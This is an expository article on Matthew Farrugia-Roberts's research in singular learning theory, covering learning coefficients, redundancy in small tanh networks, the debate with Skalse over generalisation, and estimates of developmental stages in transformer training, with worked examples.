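# Matthew Farrugia-Roberts's case for singular learning theory as groundwork for alignment

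## Background: degeneracy and the learning coefficient

Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Oxford, studies redundancy in neural networks, where different settings of a network's parameters (its internal numbers) produce identical behaviour. Neural networks are degenerate, meaning that one can change their parameters in some directions with little or no effect on performance. Degeneracy affects which solution a learning method favours when several fit the training data. Anyone who wants to align an AI system, meaning to get it to try to do what people want, needs to know which of those solutions training has produced.

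In the sole-authored paper *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023), Farrugia-Roberts pointed out that many parameter settings can implement the same function, and suggested that this redundancy may influence how learning proceeds. The step to alignment comes from *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with Farrugia-Roberts as one of three joint first authors. It argues that two networks can do equally well on the training data while computing their answers in different ways, and so behave differently on other inputs.

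Farrugia-Roberts studied at the University of Melbourne, where they wrote a master's thesis on the subject in 2022. From June 2022 to February 2024 they ran a weekly AI safety reading group with Daniel Murfet, then a mathematician at Melbourne, who has since co-authored most of Farrugia-Roberts's joint papers. In *AI Safety Reading Group at metauni*, Farrugia-Roberts recalls that three to five people attended each week and that the group had a sizable effect on their career. According to their Oxford page, they later worked as a research associate at Timaeus, an organisation that applies singular learning theory to AI safety, and moved to Oxford in 2024. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory over more than two decades. It describes Bayesian learning for models in which different parameters can give the same predictions.

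### Regular and singular models

A network's parameters are its weights and biases, a list of d numbers written w. Training adjusts w to lower the loss. In this theory the loss is the average negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct output, averaged over examples. Squared error is a special case, up to constants. L_n(w) is the loss on n training examples, and L(w) is the average loss over everything the data source could produce.

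Ordinary training returns a single parameter w, whereas a Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all possible parameters. It starts from a prior φ(w). After n examples, it multiplies φ(w) by e^(−n L_n(w)) and rescales the result to total one, which gives the posterior. Parameters that explain the data badly lose probability exponentially fast as n grows.

Classical statistics describes this process for regular models, such as a standard linear regression, where the posterior tightens into a bell curve around one best parameter. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as regular if no two parameter settings give the same predictions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. This matrix measures how strongly the predictions respond to a small change of parameters in each direction, so the second condition means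 that every small change affects the predictions. Any other model is singular.

Neural networks break both conditions. In a network with one hidden unit, f(x) = a·tanh(bx), flipping the signs of both a and b leaves the function unchanged. This kind of redundancy is fairly harmless. Farrugia-Roberts, answering a reader's questions on a forum, gave the similar example of swapping two hidden units. The swap creates equivalent parameters that are separate from each other, so one can restrict attention to a single copy and still use regular statistics. But when a is zero, b has no effect on the function, so every point on the line a = 0 is equivalent. This local redundancy makes the Fisher matrix degenerate, and restricting attention to one copy does not generally remove it.

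If the true output is zero plus noise, then for small a and b the excess loss is proportional to a²b², because tanh(bx) is close to bx. The loss is lowest along both axes, which form a cross-shaped valley. The classical theorems rely on approximating the loss with a quadratic bowl, but no such bowl approximates this shape near the point where the axes cross.

### The learning coefficient

To measure degeneracy, pick a local minimum of L, allow the loss to exceed its minimum by at most ε, and ask how much volume V(ε) of nearby parameter space qualifies. Watanabe proved that as ε shrinks towards zero,

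V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1),

where c is a positive constant, λ is a positive rational number and m is a positive whole number. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. Algebraic geometers call it the real log canonical threshold, which is why some papers write RLCT. The number m is its multiplicity, and it matters much less. Lau and colleagues introduced the version computed around one particular parameter, the local learning coefficient or LLC.

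A low λ means the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance tightens, so near-optimal parameters are plentiful and the solution is highly degenerate. Under the theory, such a solution is simple, roughly in the sense that it has a short description. When m is 1, specifying the near-optimal region takes about λ more bits each time the tolerance is halved.

Two small examples show the difference. For the loss x² + y², the parameters within ε of the minimum form a disc of radius √ε, with area πε. So λ = 1 and m = 1. For x²y², the condition becomes |xy| < √ε, and inside the square where x and y both run from −1 to 1 the area works out as

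V(ε) = 2√ε (−log ε) + 4√ε.

The leading term gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2. At ε = 0.0001, the disc has an area of about 0.0003 and the cross about 0.22, roughly 700 times as much. Reducing ε by another factor of 100 shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100 but the cross's by a factor of only about 7.

For any regular model, the good region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid and λ = d/2. In episode 31 of Filan's podcast AXRP, Murfet described the next simplest case, a model with ten parameters whose loss is a sum of only eight squares. The loss doesn't change along the other two directions, so λ is 8/2 rather than 10/2. Counting the curved directions and halving doesn't give λ in general, as the cross shows. Every second derivative of x²y² is zero at the origin, so the count there is zero, but the loss is positive everywhere off the two axes.

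Drawings of these valleys can also mislead, as Farrugia-Roberts discussed in the same forum reply. A reader had asked about the figures in introductions to the theory, where the set of minima usually crosses itself and the crossing looks like the singular point. Farrugia-Roberts compared xy with x²y², which are both zero exactly on the two axes. A singularity here is a point where the function and its gradient are both zero. The gradient of xy is (y, x), which vanishes only at the origin, so the origin is its only singularity. The gradient of x²y² is (2xy², 2x²y), which vanishes everywhere on both axes, so every zero of x²y² is singular.

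The function xy could not arise as a loss in the theory, because it takes negative values and the theory measures loss by a divergence that is never negative. Farrugia-Roberts acknowledged this but said the warning still holds, because λ depends on how the function behaves around the zero set as well as on the set itself. Lau and colleagues give an example with functions that are never negative. The loss x²y⁴ has the same cross of minima as x²y², but its λ at the origin is 1/4, because the loss rises more slowly away from one arm of the cross.

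### Free energy and the trade against accuracy

λ matters because it controls where the posterior concentrates. The free energy F of a region U around a minimum is minus the logarithm of the total unnormalised posterior weight inside U, so a region with lower F has more posterior weight.

A rough argument shows how λ gets in. After n examples, a parameter whose loss exceeds the minimum by 1/n has lost only a factor of e in weight relative to the best one. Most of the region's weight therefore comes from parameters within about 1/n of the minimum, and their volume is V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ) apart from the logarithmic factor. Multiply by e^(−nL) for the loss at the minimum itself, take minus the logarithm, and the result is

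F ≈ nL + λ log n.

The multiplicity contributes a smaller correction, −(m−1) log log n. Watanabe's proof is much harder than this because it must handle singularities of any shape, but the formula has the same form. Its first term penalizes inaccuracy and grows in proportion to the amount of data, while the second penalizes complexity and grows only logarithmically.

Suppose a network has two candidate solutions. Solution A has loss 0.51 and λ = 5. Solution B is slightly more accurate, with loss 0.50, but more complex, with λ = 10. Using natural logarithms:

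| Examples n | F of A | F of B | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 544.5 | 569.1 | A |
| 4,170 | 2,168.4 | 2,168.4 | neither |
| 10,000 | 5,146.1 | 5,092.1 | B |

At a thousand examples the less accurate solution, A, is tens of billions of times more probable under the posterior, because its free energy is lower by 24.5. B overtakes A near n = 4,170. The changeover is quick. The odds are still about 90 to 1 for A at 3,650 examples, but about 110 to 1 for B by 4,700. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), which Farrugia-Roberts co-wrote, describes such jumps at critical sample sizes as the feature that separates singular models from regular ones, and compares them to phase transitions in physics. In a regular model every solution has the same λ, d/2, so complexity can never affect which solution is more probable.

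If A and B had the same loss, more data would only increase B's disadvantage, which would grow as n⁵ and reach a factor of 10²⁰ at ten thousand examples. *Patterning* (2026), following Watanabe, states the general principle that among solutions with equal loss, the posterior favours the one with the lower local learning coefficient. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues base their alignment argument on the case of unequal losses. There A stands for a simple but misaligned solution and B for an aligned one that is more accurate and more complex, and the posterior may prefer A while n is small.

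The numbers for A and B are invented, but real networks show the same pattern. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) analyses a tiny network that compresses six inputs into two dimensions, and whose solutions look like polygons. A five-sided solution has loss 0.06874 and λ = 7. The six-sided one has loss 0.04819 and λ = 8.5. Its λ is 1.5 higher because the data constrain three more parameters, each of which adds 0.5. A variant of the five-sided solution also has λ = 8.5, but its loss is 0.06180, so to leading order it ranks below the six-sided one at every sample size.

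### Estimating λ in a trained network

λ is rarely known exactly. Even for three-layer networks, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper bounds, partly because an earlier formula produced results far from the known values in some cases. Researchers estimate λ for larger networks.

Lau and colleagues do this by sampling near the trained parameter w*. Starting there, they run a noisy version of gradient descent. Each step follows the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data, adds a pull back towards w* so that the walk stays local, and adds random noise. They record the loss along the way, and the estimate is

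λ̂ = (n / log n) × (average loss during the walk − loss at w*).

If small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss, the solution is degenerate and λ̂ is low. With ten thousand examples, an average rise of 0.005 gives an estimate of about 5.4. The scaling factor is needed because the walk runs at a temperature of log n, at which each ordinary curved direction raises the average loss by log n / 2n. Multiplying by the factor turns this into one half per direction, which matches λ = d/2 for a regular model.

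The best check comes from deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply by matrices and whose true λ is known from theory. The estimates agreed with the theory in models of up to 100 million parameters, even when the team ran the estimator at a point found by training rather than at an exact minimum. This supports the method, though linear networks are an easy test. For ResNet18, a standard image classifier, there is no known true value to compare with, and Lau and colleagues advise reading the estimates only relative to one another. In those comparisons, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all went with a lower LLC and better test accuracy, even where the training loss had fallen to zero and no longer differed between runs.

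### From the posterior to a training run

People train large networks by stochastic gradient descent rather than Bayesian updating. Gradient descent moves a single parameter setting downhill, one small batch of data at a time. A posterior can shift its weight from A to B however far apart they lie, whereas gradient descent has to find a path from its current position. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent need not find the parameters to which the posterior gives most weight. To apply the theory to training, they adopt the hypothesis that the parameters gradient descent tends to reach at a given step resemble those the posterior weights most heavily for some sample size, which grows as training goes on. Murfet told Filan that this link between the posterior and training lacks a rigorous justification, and Elliott and colleagues still called it conjectural in 2026.

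The free energy formula also describes the limit of unlimited data, and the terms it omits can matter a lot at finite n. If they added 20 to B's free energy relative to A's, the crossing in the example would move from about 4,170 examples to about 6,380. Critics have since raised this objection to using the theory on real networks. Murfet conceded in the same interview that, because nobody knows all the lower-order terms, the predicted jumps might not appear even in toy systems, and that one has to run the experiment to find out.

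## 2022–2023: redundancy in small networks and the dispute over generalisation

Farrugia-Roberts started with networks small enough that one can list every redundancy exactly. Their master's thesis, *Structural Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, dates from October 2022. Murfet's website, The Rising Sea, lists it a year after Liam Carroll's thesis on phase transitions in neural networks. Two sole-authored papers from 2023 present results from Farrugia-Roberts's thesis. One, on functional equivalence, describes all the parameters that compute a given function. The other examines how far one can shrink a network without changing the function it computes.

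### Redundant units

Both papers study a network with one input, one output and a single layer of h hidden units:

f(x) = d + a₁ tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + a_h tanh(b_h x + c_h).

Each unit has an incoming weight b, a bias c and an outgoing weight a, and d is a constant added at the end. The mathematician Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that a smaller network can compute the same function exactly when at least one of these conditions holds:

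- Some unit has a = 0. It contributes nothing, so one can delete it.
- Some unit has b = 0. It contributes the constant a·tanh(c), which one can add to d before deleting the unit.
- Two units have the same b and the same c. Their outputs are proportional, so one can merge them and add their outgoing weights.
- Two units have opposite b and opposite c. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), one can merge these too, subtracting one outgoing weight from the other.

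A parameter that meets any of the conditions is reducible, and its rank is the smallest number of units that could compute its function. Sussmann showed that an irreducible parameter's only equivalent settings come from swapping units or flipping the signs of all of a unit's weights. In a network with two units, these settings form a set of eight isolated points.

Farrugia-Roberts extended this to the reducible case with an algorithm that puts any parameter into a standard form. It removes redundant units one at a time, using the four operations above, and sets their weights to zero. It then flips signs so that every remaining incoming weight is positive, and sorts the units by incoming weight, breaking ties by bias. Two parameters compute the same function exactly when they have the same standard form. Running the algorithm backwards gives all the equivalents of a parameter. Each possible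 sequence of removals, flips and swaps gives one simple set of parameters, and the full set of equivalents is the union of these.

### Two units doing the work of one

Take two units without biases, and look for every setting with

a₁ tanh(b₁x) + a₂ tanh(b₂x) = 2 tanh(x).

One unit would be enough, so the rank is 1. The solutions form twelve straight lines in the four-dimensional space of (a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂):

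| Situation | Equations | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| The units share the work | b₁ = ±1, b₂ = ±1, b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ = 2 | 4 |
| Unit 1 works, unit 2 has no outgoing weight | (a₁, b₁) = ±(2, 1), a₂ = 0, b₂ free | 2 |
| Unit 1 works, unit 2 has no incoming weight | (a₁, b₁) = ±(2, 1), b₂ = 0, a₂ free | 2 |
| Unit 2 works, unit 1 is idle in either way | as above, with the units exchanged | 4 |

The lines meet at twelve points. On one line, unit 1 computes the whole function with (a₁, b₁) = (2, 1), while a₂ = 0 and b₂ is free. At b₂ = 0 it meets the line on which a₂ is free instead. At b₂ = 1 it meets the line a₁ + a₂ = 2, along which the two units can contribute in any proportion, and at b₂ = −1 it meets the line a₁ − a₂ = 2. Four lines have a zero outgoing weight and a free incoming weight, and each has three such crossings.

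The crossings make it possible to swap the two units without changing the function along the way. Starting from (2, 1, 0, 0), b₂ can rise to 1 with no effect, because a₂ is zero. Then a₁ can fall from 2 to 0 while a₂ rises from 0 to 2. Finally, b₁ can fall to 0, which gives (0, 0, 2, 1), the starting point with its units swapped. In an irreducible network, the same swap would require a jump between isolated points.

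Farrugia-Roberts proved that something similar is possible for every reducible parameter. A path made of straight segments, all of it within the set of equivalents, joins any two parameters in the set. The proof uses an idle unit as temporary storage while the others change places. If the function needs at most half of the available units, seven segments always suffice, because there is room to move all the working units at once. (This bound is new in the paper; the rest of the path result is in the thesis.) Some pairs in the example need all seven:

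(2, 1, 5, 0) → (2, 1, 0, 0) → (2, 1, 0, 1) → (0, 1, 2, 1) → (0, −1, 2, 1) → (−2, −1, 0, 1) → (−2, −1, 0, 0) → (−2, −1, 5, 0).

Equivalent parameters have equal loss, so the loss is constant along these paths, and a reducible parameter at a minimum is always degenerate. As with the loss x²y⁴ earlier, how degenerate it is depends on both the set's shape and how fast the loss rises away from the set. Suppose the data come from 2 tanh(x) plus noise. Where one unit is idle, three independent directions change the function to first order, so λ = 3/2. At (1, 1, 1, 1), where each unit contributes tanh(x), only two directions do. Raising b₁ while lowering b₂ by the same amount changes the function only to second order, so the loss rises with the fourth power of the change. This direction therefore adds 1/4 to λ instead of 1/2, for a total of 5/4. The crossing at (2, 1, 0, 0) looks more singular, but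 λ is still 3/2 and only the multiplicity increases, to 2. A function that requires both units has λ = 2.

So in this network a simpler function does get a lower λ. But reducible parameters are rare. The paper's abstract calls them a "vanishing minority", and a parameter drawn at random from a continuous distribution is irreducible with probability one. Farrugia-Roberts answered that training does not draw parameters at random and may favour simpler solutions. That is a reason to check whether trained networks reach reducible parameters, but not yet evidence that they do. The best evidence they cited was 2021 work by Casper and colleagues, who found many units with weak or correlated outputs in trained networks and could delete or merge them without much loss of performance.

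### Parameters close to reducible ones

Units with weak or correlated outputs are only nearly redundant, so Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, studied parameters close to reducible ones. Because similar parameters compute similar functions, a network whose parameter is close to a reducible one is at least approximately compressible.

Finding the rank of a given parameter is easy. The algorithm sorts the units, merges the matching ones and counts those left, in time proportional to h log h for h units. Farrugia-Roberts then defines the proximate rank as the lowest rank reachable by changing each weight by at most ε. Suppose three units have no biases, outgoing weights of 1, and incoming weights of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, with ε = 0.1. Moving all three incoming weights to 1.1 lets the units merge, so the proximate rank is 1. Farrugia-Roberts also gives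 a quick greedy method, which returns 2 in this case because it starts a group at 1.0, adds 1.1, and then starts another group for 1.2, which is too far from 1.0.

No fast method can avoid such errors in every case, unless P = NP. If each unit is plotted as a point with coordinates (b, c), merging as many units as possible amounts to covering the points with as few squares of side 2ε as possible. Farrugia-Roberts proved that this covering problem is NP-complete by encoding logical formulas as patterns of points, and concluded that bounding the proximate rank is also NP-complete. They cautioned against overinterpreting this result, because the proof relies on contrived networks and people routinely get good answers to other NP-complete problems, such as clustering. The greedy method also never underestimates the proximate rank, so a low result establishes that a network is close to a compressible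 one.

A more serious limit is that a compressible network need not be near a reducible parameter, because two networks can behave alike with very different parameters and practical compression only needs to preserve behaviour on relevant inputs. Farrugia-Roberts left open how often trained networks are near a reducible parameter and which further redundancies larger architectures have. The first three of Sussmann's conditions apply to any feed-forward layer, but attention, normalisation and interactions between layers add others that nobody had catalogued. *Losslessly Compressible Neural Network Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2024), a workshop version of this work, kept the exact algorithms and described the set of parameters with at most a given rank as a union of linear subspaces.

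### The 2023 summit

Neither of the 2023 papers makes an argument about alignment, but in June 2023 Farrugia-Roberts attended a two-week meeting in Berkeley on the connection between singular learning theory and alignment. *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* (Lin, 2023) announced a week of tutorials followed by a week of research talks. The organisers hoped to use the theory to understand what happens during learning, and so to give AI systems desirable traits. They thought it useful to know what structure a system contains and how training builds it, but wrote that this knowledge would not solve alignment on its own.

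A research agenda called developmental interpretability came out of the summit. Its aim is to study a network's internal structure by tracking the stages in which that structure forms during training. If a network acquires its abilities in distinct steps, researchers could look for each step as it happens, which may be easier than analysing the finished network.

### Skalse's criticism

Joar Skalse, who had written with Farrugia-Roberts on reward learning, also attended the summit and left sceptical of the theory. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) argued that it does not explain why neural networks generalise, that is, why they do well on examples outside their training data.

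A polynomial with 500,000 coefficients fitted to 50,000 points will probably predict new points badly, but a network with 500,000 parameters trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits will do well on new images. Redundant parameters can't fully explain the difference, because the same network can usually fit randomly assigned labels too. Since the network can represent solutions that generalise badly but training tends not to find them, it must have an inductive bias towards solutions that generalise well.

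Some introductions to singular learning theory seemed to explain generalisation. They argued that the posterior favours solutions with low λ, which have fewer effective parameters and therefore compute simpler functions, and that simpler functions generalise better. Skalse objected to the step from low λ to a simple function. A learner's inductive bias depends on its prior and on its parameter-function map, which determines the function each parameter setting computes. Watanabe's theorems hold for a huge range of maps, including ones that give complicated functions a lower λ than simple ones, so the theorems alone can't show that a learner is biased towards simple functions.

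The example was a polynomial with 15 parameters. As readers' comments on the post give it, the model was originally

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴,

with a single data point at (1, 1). Both f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ fit it. The constant is the natural guess, and Skalse claimed that x⁴ has the lower λ. A reader objected that the constant came out ahead in this model, and Skalse agreed that the parameters were the wrong way round. Reversing them makes the constant term a product of five parameters and leaves the coefficient of x⁴ as a single one.

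λ is the same for both functions, whichever way round the parameters go. If the data source covers at least five different inputs, which is enough to distinguish the polynomials, the loss behaves like a sum of five squared errors, one for each coefficient. No two coefficients share a parameter, so their contributions to λ add up. If the correct value of a coefficient is not zero, its parameters have one direction that changes the product, which contributes 1/2. If the correct value is zero, the squared error is the square of a product, like the loss x²y² with its cross-shaped valley, and it also contributes 1/2. Every polynomial in the model therefore has λ = 5/2.

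The multiplicity does differ. A product of k parameters that should equal zero adds k − 1 to it, so in the reversed model the multiplicity is 7 for the constant and 11 for x⁴. The posterior still favours x⁴, but only by a factor that grows like (log n)⁴, slower than any power of n. With the single data point, the theory gives even less reason to prefer either solution. The loss at x = 1 depends only on the sum of the coefficients, so both solutions lie on one smooth surface of perfect fits, where λ = 1/2.

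Skalse's polynomial example fails, but a smaller model supports the conclusion that a more complicated function can have a lower λ than a simpler one. Let f(x) = a³ + bx⁴. If the true function is the constant 1, both parameters contribute 1/2 and λ = 1. If the true function is x⁴, then a must be zero, the loss rises only as a⁶ in that direction, and λ = 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3. Murfet granted in the comments that models of this kind exist, but did not settle the values in the original example.

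### What Murfet and Skalse agreed on

Murfet replied that λ is meant to measure how many bits it takes to specify a function within a particular model, not how simple the function is in itself. That number can be low for a function that people find complicated. Skalse knew this, and said the example was meant to show it.

Murfet then split the puzzle into two questions. The first was how a model with more parameters than it needs can generalise well at all, when classical statistics penalises every parameter. Murfet thought the theory came close to answering this, provided that the limit of unlimited data is a fair guide and that training resembles Bayesian updating closely enough. The second was why neural networks in particular generalise well on the data people care about. Murfet said the theory was far from answering this, since it did not identify what sets neural networks apart from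 other singular models. Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism.

They disagreed about how much the theory still contributes. Murfet pointed to a formula of Watanabe's for the average error on new data,

G(n) ≈ L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is roughly the lowest achievable loss and ν is a second quantity from the theory, the singular fluctuation. It turns the question of why networks generalise into the question of why L₀, λ and ν are low for networks on natural data. Skalse accepted that this was a real step but expected more from studying the parameter-function map directly. On Skalse's account, a random setting of a network's parameters is exponentially more likely to give a simple function than a complicated one, and gradient descent behaves roughly like drawing at random from the settings that fit the data. Another commenter replied that the mathematical argument for such a bias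 covers any simple parameter-function map, including those of polynomial models that generalise badly. If so, Skalse's account also needs some further fact about neural networks.

In *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, Foré objected that λ is calculated from the prior and the parameter-function map, so the theory does depend on them. This is correct, and the calculations above rely on it. But it doesn't answer Skalse's point that the general theorems hold whether or not the map is helpful. One still has to calculate λ for actual networks and see whether it is lower for simpler functions.

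Farrugia-Roberts does not seem to have published a reply to Skalse, but one commenter sketched an argument that rests on the same redundancies as Farrugia-Roberts's small networks. If a network with three hidden units generates the data and the learner has four, the spare unit gives the best solutions extra directions in which the network's output doesn't change, and so a lower λ. In the tanh example above, λ likewise falls from 2 to 5/4 when one unit would be enough. Skalse thought that one could probably turn the sketch into a proof, but only by assuming that small networks describe the world well. Skalse also called the polynomial example pathological, and said that low λ almost certainly does go with simplicity in neural networks. The remaining criticism was that this is an additional fact about networks, which Watanabe's theorems do not establish.

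Murfet conceded that popular accounts had led people to believe the theory explained more than it did, and called the criticism of those accounts fair. Murfet thought the theory's value at that point was in understanding phase transitions and the structures that emerge during training. Skalse had made a similar point in the original post, saying the theory might well help with the problem of sudden changes in what a network learns.

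## 2024–2025: stages of learning in transformers and the argument for alignment

Planning for an organisation to pursue this research began in June 2023, the month of the Berkeley summit. In October, *Announcing Timaeus* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) introduced Timaeus, a research group that would start with singular learning theory and developmental interpretability. It had a first grant of $142,000 and Murfet as research director. The announcement lists Farrugia-Roberts, then a research assistant in David Krueger's AI safety lab at Cambridge, as a collaborator, with a note that being listed does not imply endorsing Timaeus's views. Murfet reports in *Daniel Murfet (Dan)* that he left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus.

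The agenda depended on the hypothesis that many of the important structures inside a network form in sudden transitions. Researchers who detected a transition in time might even prevent a dangerous capability or value from forming. The founders acknowledged that this hypothesis was the weak point, because transitions do happen in training but nobody knew how common they were or whether they made a good target for alignment work.

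Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who counted the agenda among the most interesting in the field, thought alignment needed an explanation of generalisation more than an explanation of sudden learning, because an alignment method has to produce behaviour that carries over correctly to new situations. The theory might explain generalisation whether or not learning is sudden. Kosoy also thought the theory still needed a link from ideal Bayesian updating, which takes too much computation to carry out, to gradient descent or some other practical method, and an account of what makes neural networks special among singular models. The latter point is close to Skalse's criticism.

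Timaeus had similar doubts. Its February 2024 progress update, *Timaeus's First Four Months*, lists as a main uncertainty whether anyone could estimate the theory's central quantities at sufficient scale and whether its predictions held for realistic models, especially language models.

### Stages in two small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeatedly estimated the LLC as they trained two transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Farrugia-Roberts led the writing of the main text and helped with code and tuning for one of the transformers. Murfet had the idea of using the LLC to divide training into stages.

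One transformer had two layers and about 3 million parameters, and learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in ordinary text. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned in-context linear regression. In this task, each input sequence is generated using a hidden list of numbers t. The sequence contains several inputs x, each with an output equal to t·x plus noise, and the transformer must predict the output for the next x. Memorising old answers doesn't help because t is new for every sequence.

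The team smoothed each LLC curve and used the places where it went flat as boundaries between stages, reasoning that a network settles briefly near one solution before it moves towards another. Each run had five stages. The team then looked for changes in behaviour and internal structure within each stage.

| Stage | Language model | Regression model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steps 0–900: predicts from the current token alone | Steps 0–1,000: predicts zero, whatever the examples |
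| 2 | 900–6,500: learns common sequences of three or four tokens | 1,000–40,000: learns to infer the rule from the examples |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500: previous-token heads form | 40,000–126,000: gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000: induction heads form | 126,000–320,000: gets worse still on such inputs |
| 5 | No significant change found | No significant change found |

Both models first learned the best prediction that ignores everything earlier in the sequence. For the regression model this is zero, because the rules average to zero. By the end of its first stage, the language model's predictions were within 0.3 nats (about 0.4 bits) of the frequencies with which one token follows another.

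In stages 3 and 4, the language model developed an induction circuit, a mechanism that Olsson and colleagues had described in 2022. It consists of attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. A previous-token head records, at each position, which token came just before. An induction head uses these records to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If "Farrugia" preceded "Roberts" once, the model will predict "Roberts" the next time "Farrugia" appears.

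The match is encouraging because the LLC estimate uses no information about token frequencies or attention heads. Training runs from other random starting points gave similar stages. In the regression model, the team also tried statistics of the loss's second derivatives, which are more commonly used to describe its shape, but these showed no clear boundaries between stages. As with the cross-shaped valley, second derivatives can miss differences that λ measures.

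But the match is looser than it looks in the table. The team drew the boundaries first and then searched for changes using measures designed for each task, which gave them some freedom to find a change. The heads of the induction circuit had begun to work together in stage 2, and the previous-token heads were still strengthening in stage 4. Strictly, the LLC is also defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a half-trained network may not be at one, although the estimates were stable.

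Hoogland and colleagues called their result preliminary evidence of a link between degeneracy and development, and left causation to later work. Degeneracy might drive development, or a change in structure might alter both the LLC and the behaviour. A later version of the paper replaced "Drives" in the title with "and". Hoogland and colleagues also did not claim that other transformers would go through the same stages.

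The LLC fell in stage 3 of the language model and in stages 3 and 4 of the regression model. This is the opposite of the example of solutions A and B, where more data moves the posterior from the simpler solution to the more complex one. Hoogland and colleagues found a possible reason in the regression model. Many weights in its last normalisation layer shrank to zero, so its output came to depend on a handful of internal dimensions and many other parameters stopped mattering. The free energy formula allows the LLC to fall, since a lower λ at the same loss reduces F, but Hoogland and colleagues described a full theoretical account of these stages as an open problem.

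### From a general method to memorised tasks

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, including Farrugia-Roberts, tested the more specific prediction that a network will move from a simple solution to a more accurate and complex one during training. They again used in-context linear regression, but now drew the rule, or task, for each training sequence from a fixed list of M tasks. They trained a transformer with 2.65 million parameters for 150,000 steps at each of many values of M, from 1 to 32,768, and once with an unlimited supply of tasks.

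There are two good ways to solve this problem. Ridge regression fits a rule to the examples seen so far, with a pull towards zero:

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY.

Here X and Y hold the example inputs and outputs, σ² is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression works for any rule, including new ones. The specialised solution, which the paper calls dMMSE, requires the transformer to have memorised the M tasks in some form. It takes a weighted average of them, giving task m a weight proportional to

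exp(−(sum of task m's squared errors so far) / 2σ²).

A one-dimensional case shows the difference. Suppose σ² is 0.125, as in the experiment, the known tasks are t = 1 and t = −1, and the first example is x = 1, y = 0.8. Ridge regression estimates t as 0.8/1.125, or about 0.71. The specialised solution estimates almost exactly 1, because −1 fits so badly. If the true task is t = 1, the specialised estimate is better. But if the true task is a new one, t = 0.8, ridge regression will approach 0.8 as examples accumulate, while the specialised solution will stay at 1.

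For any finite M, the specialised solution has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks. Its advantage over ridge regression shrinks as M grows, because a larger set of random tasks more closely resembles the unlimited supply, for which ridge regression is optimal.

The fully trained transformers behaved like the specialised solution with up to 128 tasks and like ridge regression with 362 or more. The runs with 182 and 256 tasks ended somewhere between the two.

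When the number of tasks, M, was between 16 and 128, the loss on new tasks first fell towards the level of ridge regression and then rose again as the transformer specialised. The turning point came at about step 2,570 with 16 tasks, 9,200 with 64 and 14,700 with 128. Carroll and colleagues also reduced every transformer's outputs on a shared set of 512 sequences to two dimensions and plotted the path of each run. For these values of M, the paths bent towards ridge regression on the way to the specialised solution. The plot alone would be weak evidence, because the method can produce turning points from random drift, but they trusted it because it agreed with the loss on new tasks.

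Their explanation uses the free energy formula. Leaving out the smaller terms, the posterior switches from a simple solution to a more accurate one when

n / log n = (difference in λ) / (difference in loss).

For solutions A and B, the right-hand side is 5/0.01 = 500, which puts the switch near 4,170 examples. If the difference in λ doubles and the difference in loss halves, the right-hand side becomes 2,000 and the switch moves to about 19,800 examples. Carroll and colleagues expected a longer list of tasks to increase the difference in λ and reduce the difference in loss, because the model would have more to memorise and would gain less from doing so. With very few tasks, the specialised solution should be both simpler and more accurate than ridge regression, so training should go straight to it. With an intermediate number of tasks, training should pass near ridge regression before switching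 to the specialised solution. With many tasks, the switch should come too late to see.

The measured losses fit this account, and the LLC estimates partly fit it. Among transformers that ended up specialised, the estimate rose with M and crossed the level for ridge regression at around the values of M where the detour first appeared, as the theory predicts. But above M = 32 the estimate stopped rising. Carroll and colleagues suggested that these transformers may only partly approximate the specialised solution. At 362 tasks and above, no transformer specialised, so there were none to measure. Some of the sampling runs used for the estimates at small M had also not fully settled.

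They also tracked the LLC during training. At some of the smaller intermediate values of M, it jumped near the turning point, as expected if a complex solution was replacing a simple one. At larger values, the jump was faint or missing.

The runs with high M, the number of tasks, are harder to explain. Under Bayesian updating, transformers should eventually abandon ridge regression for every finite M, but those with 362 or more tasks kept using it throughout training. They may have been too small to hold that many tasks, and smaller transformers did stop specialising at slightly lower M. Too little training is a less likely explanation, since with 182 and 256 tasks the turning point came before step 30,000 of 150,000. Training may also lose flexibility as weights collapse, or depart from Bayesian updating. Carroll and colleagues reached no conclusion, so they did not supply the link from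 Bayesian updating to gradient descent that Kosoy had said was missing.

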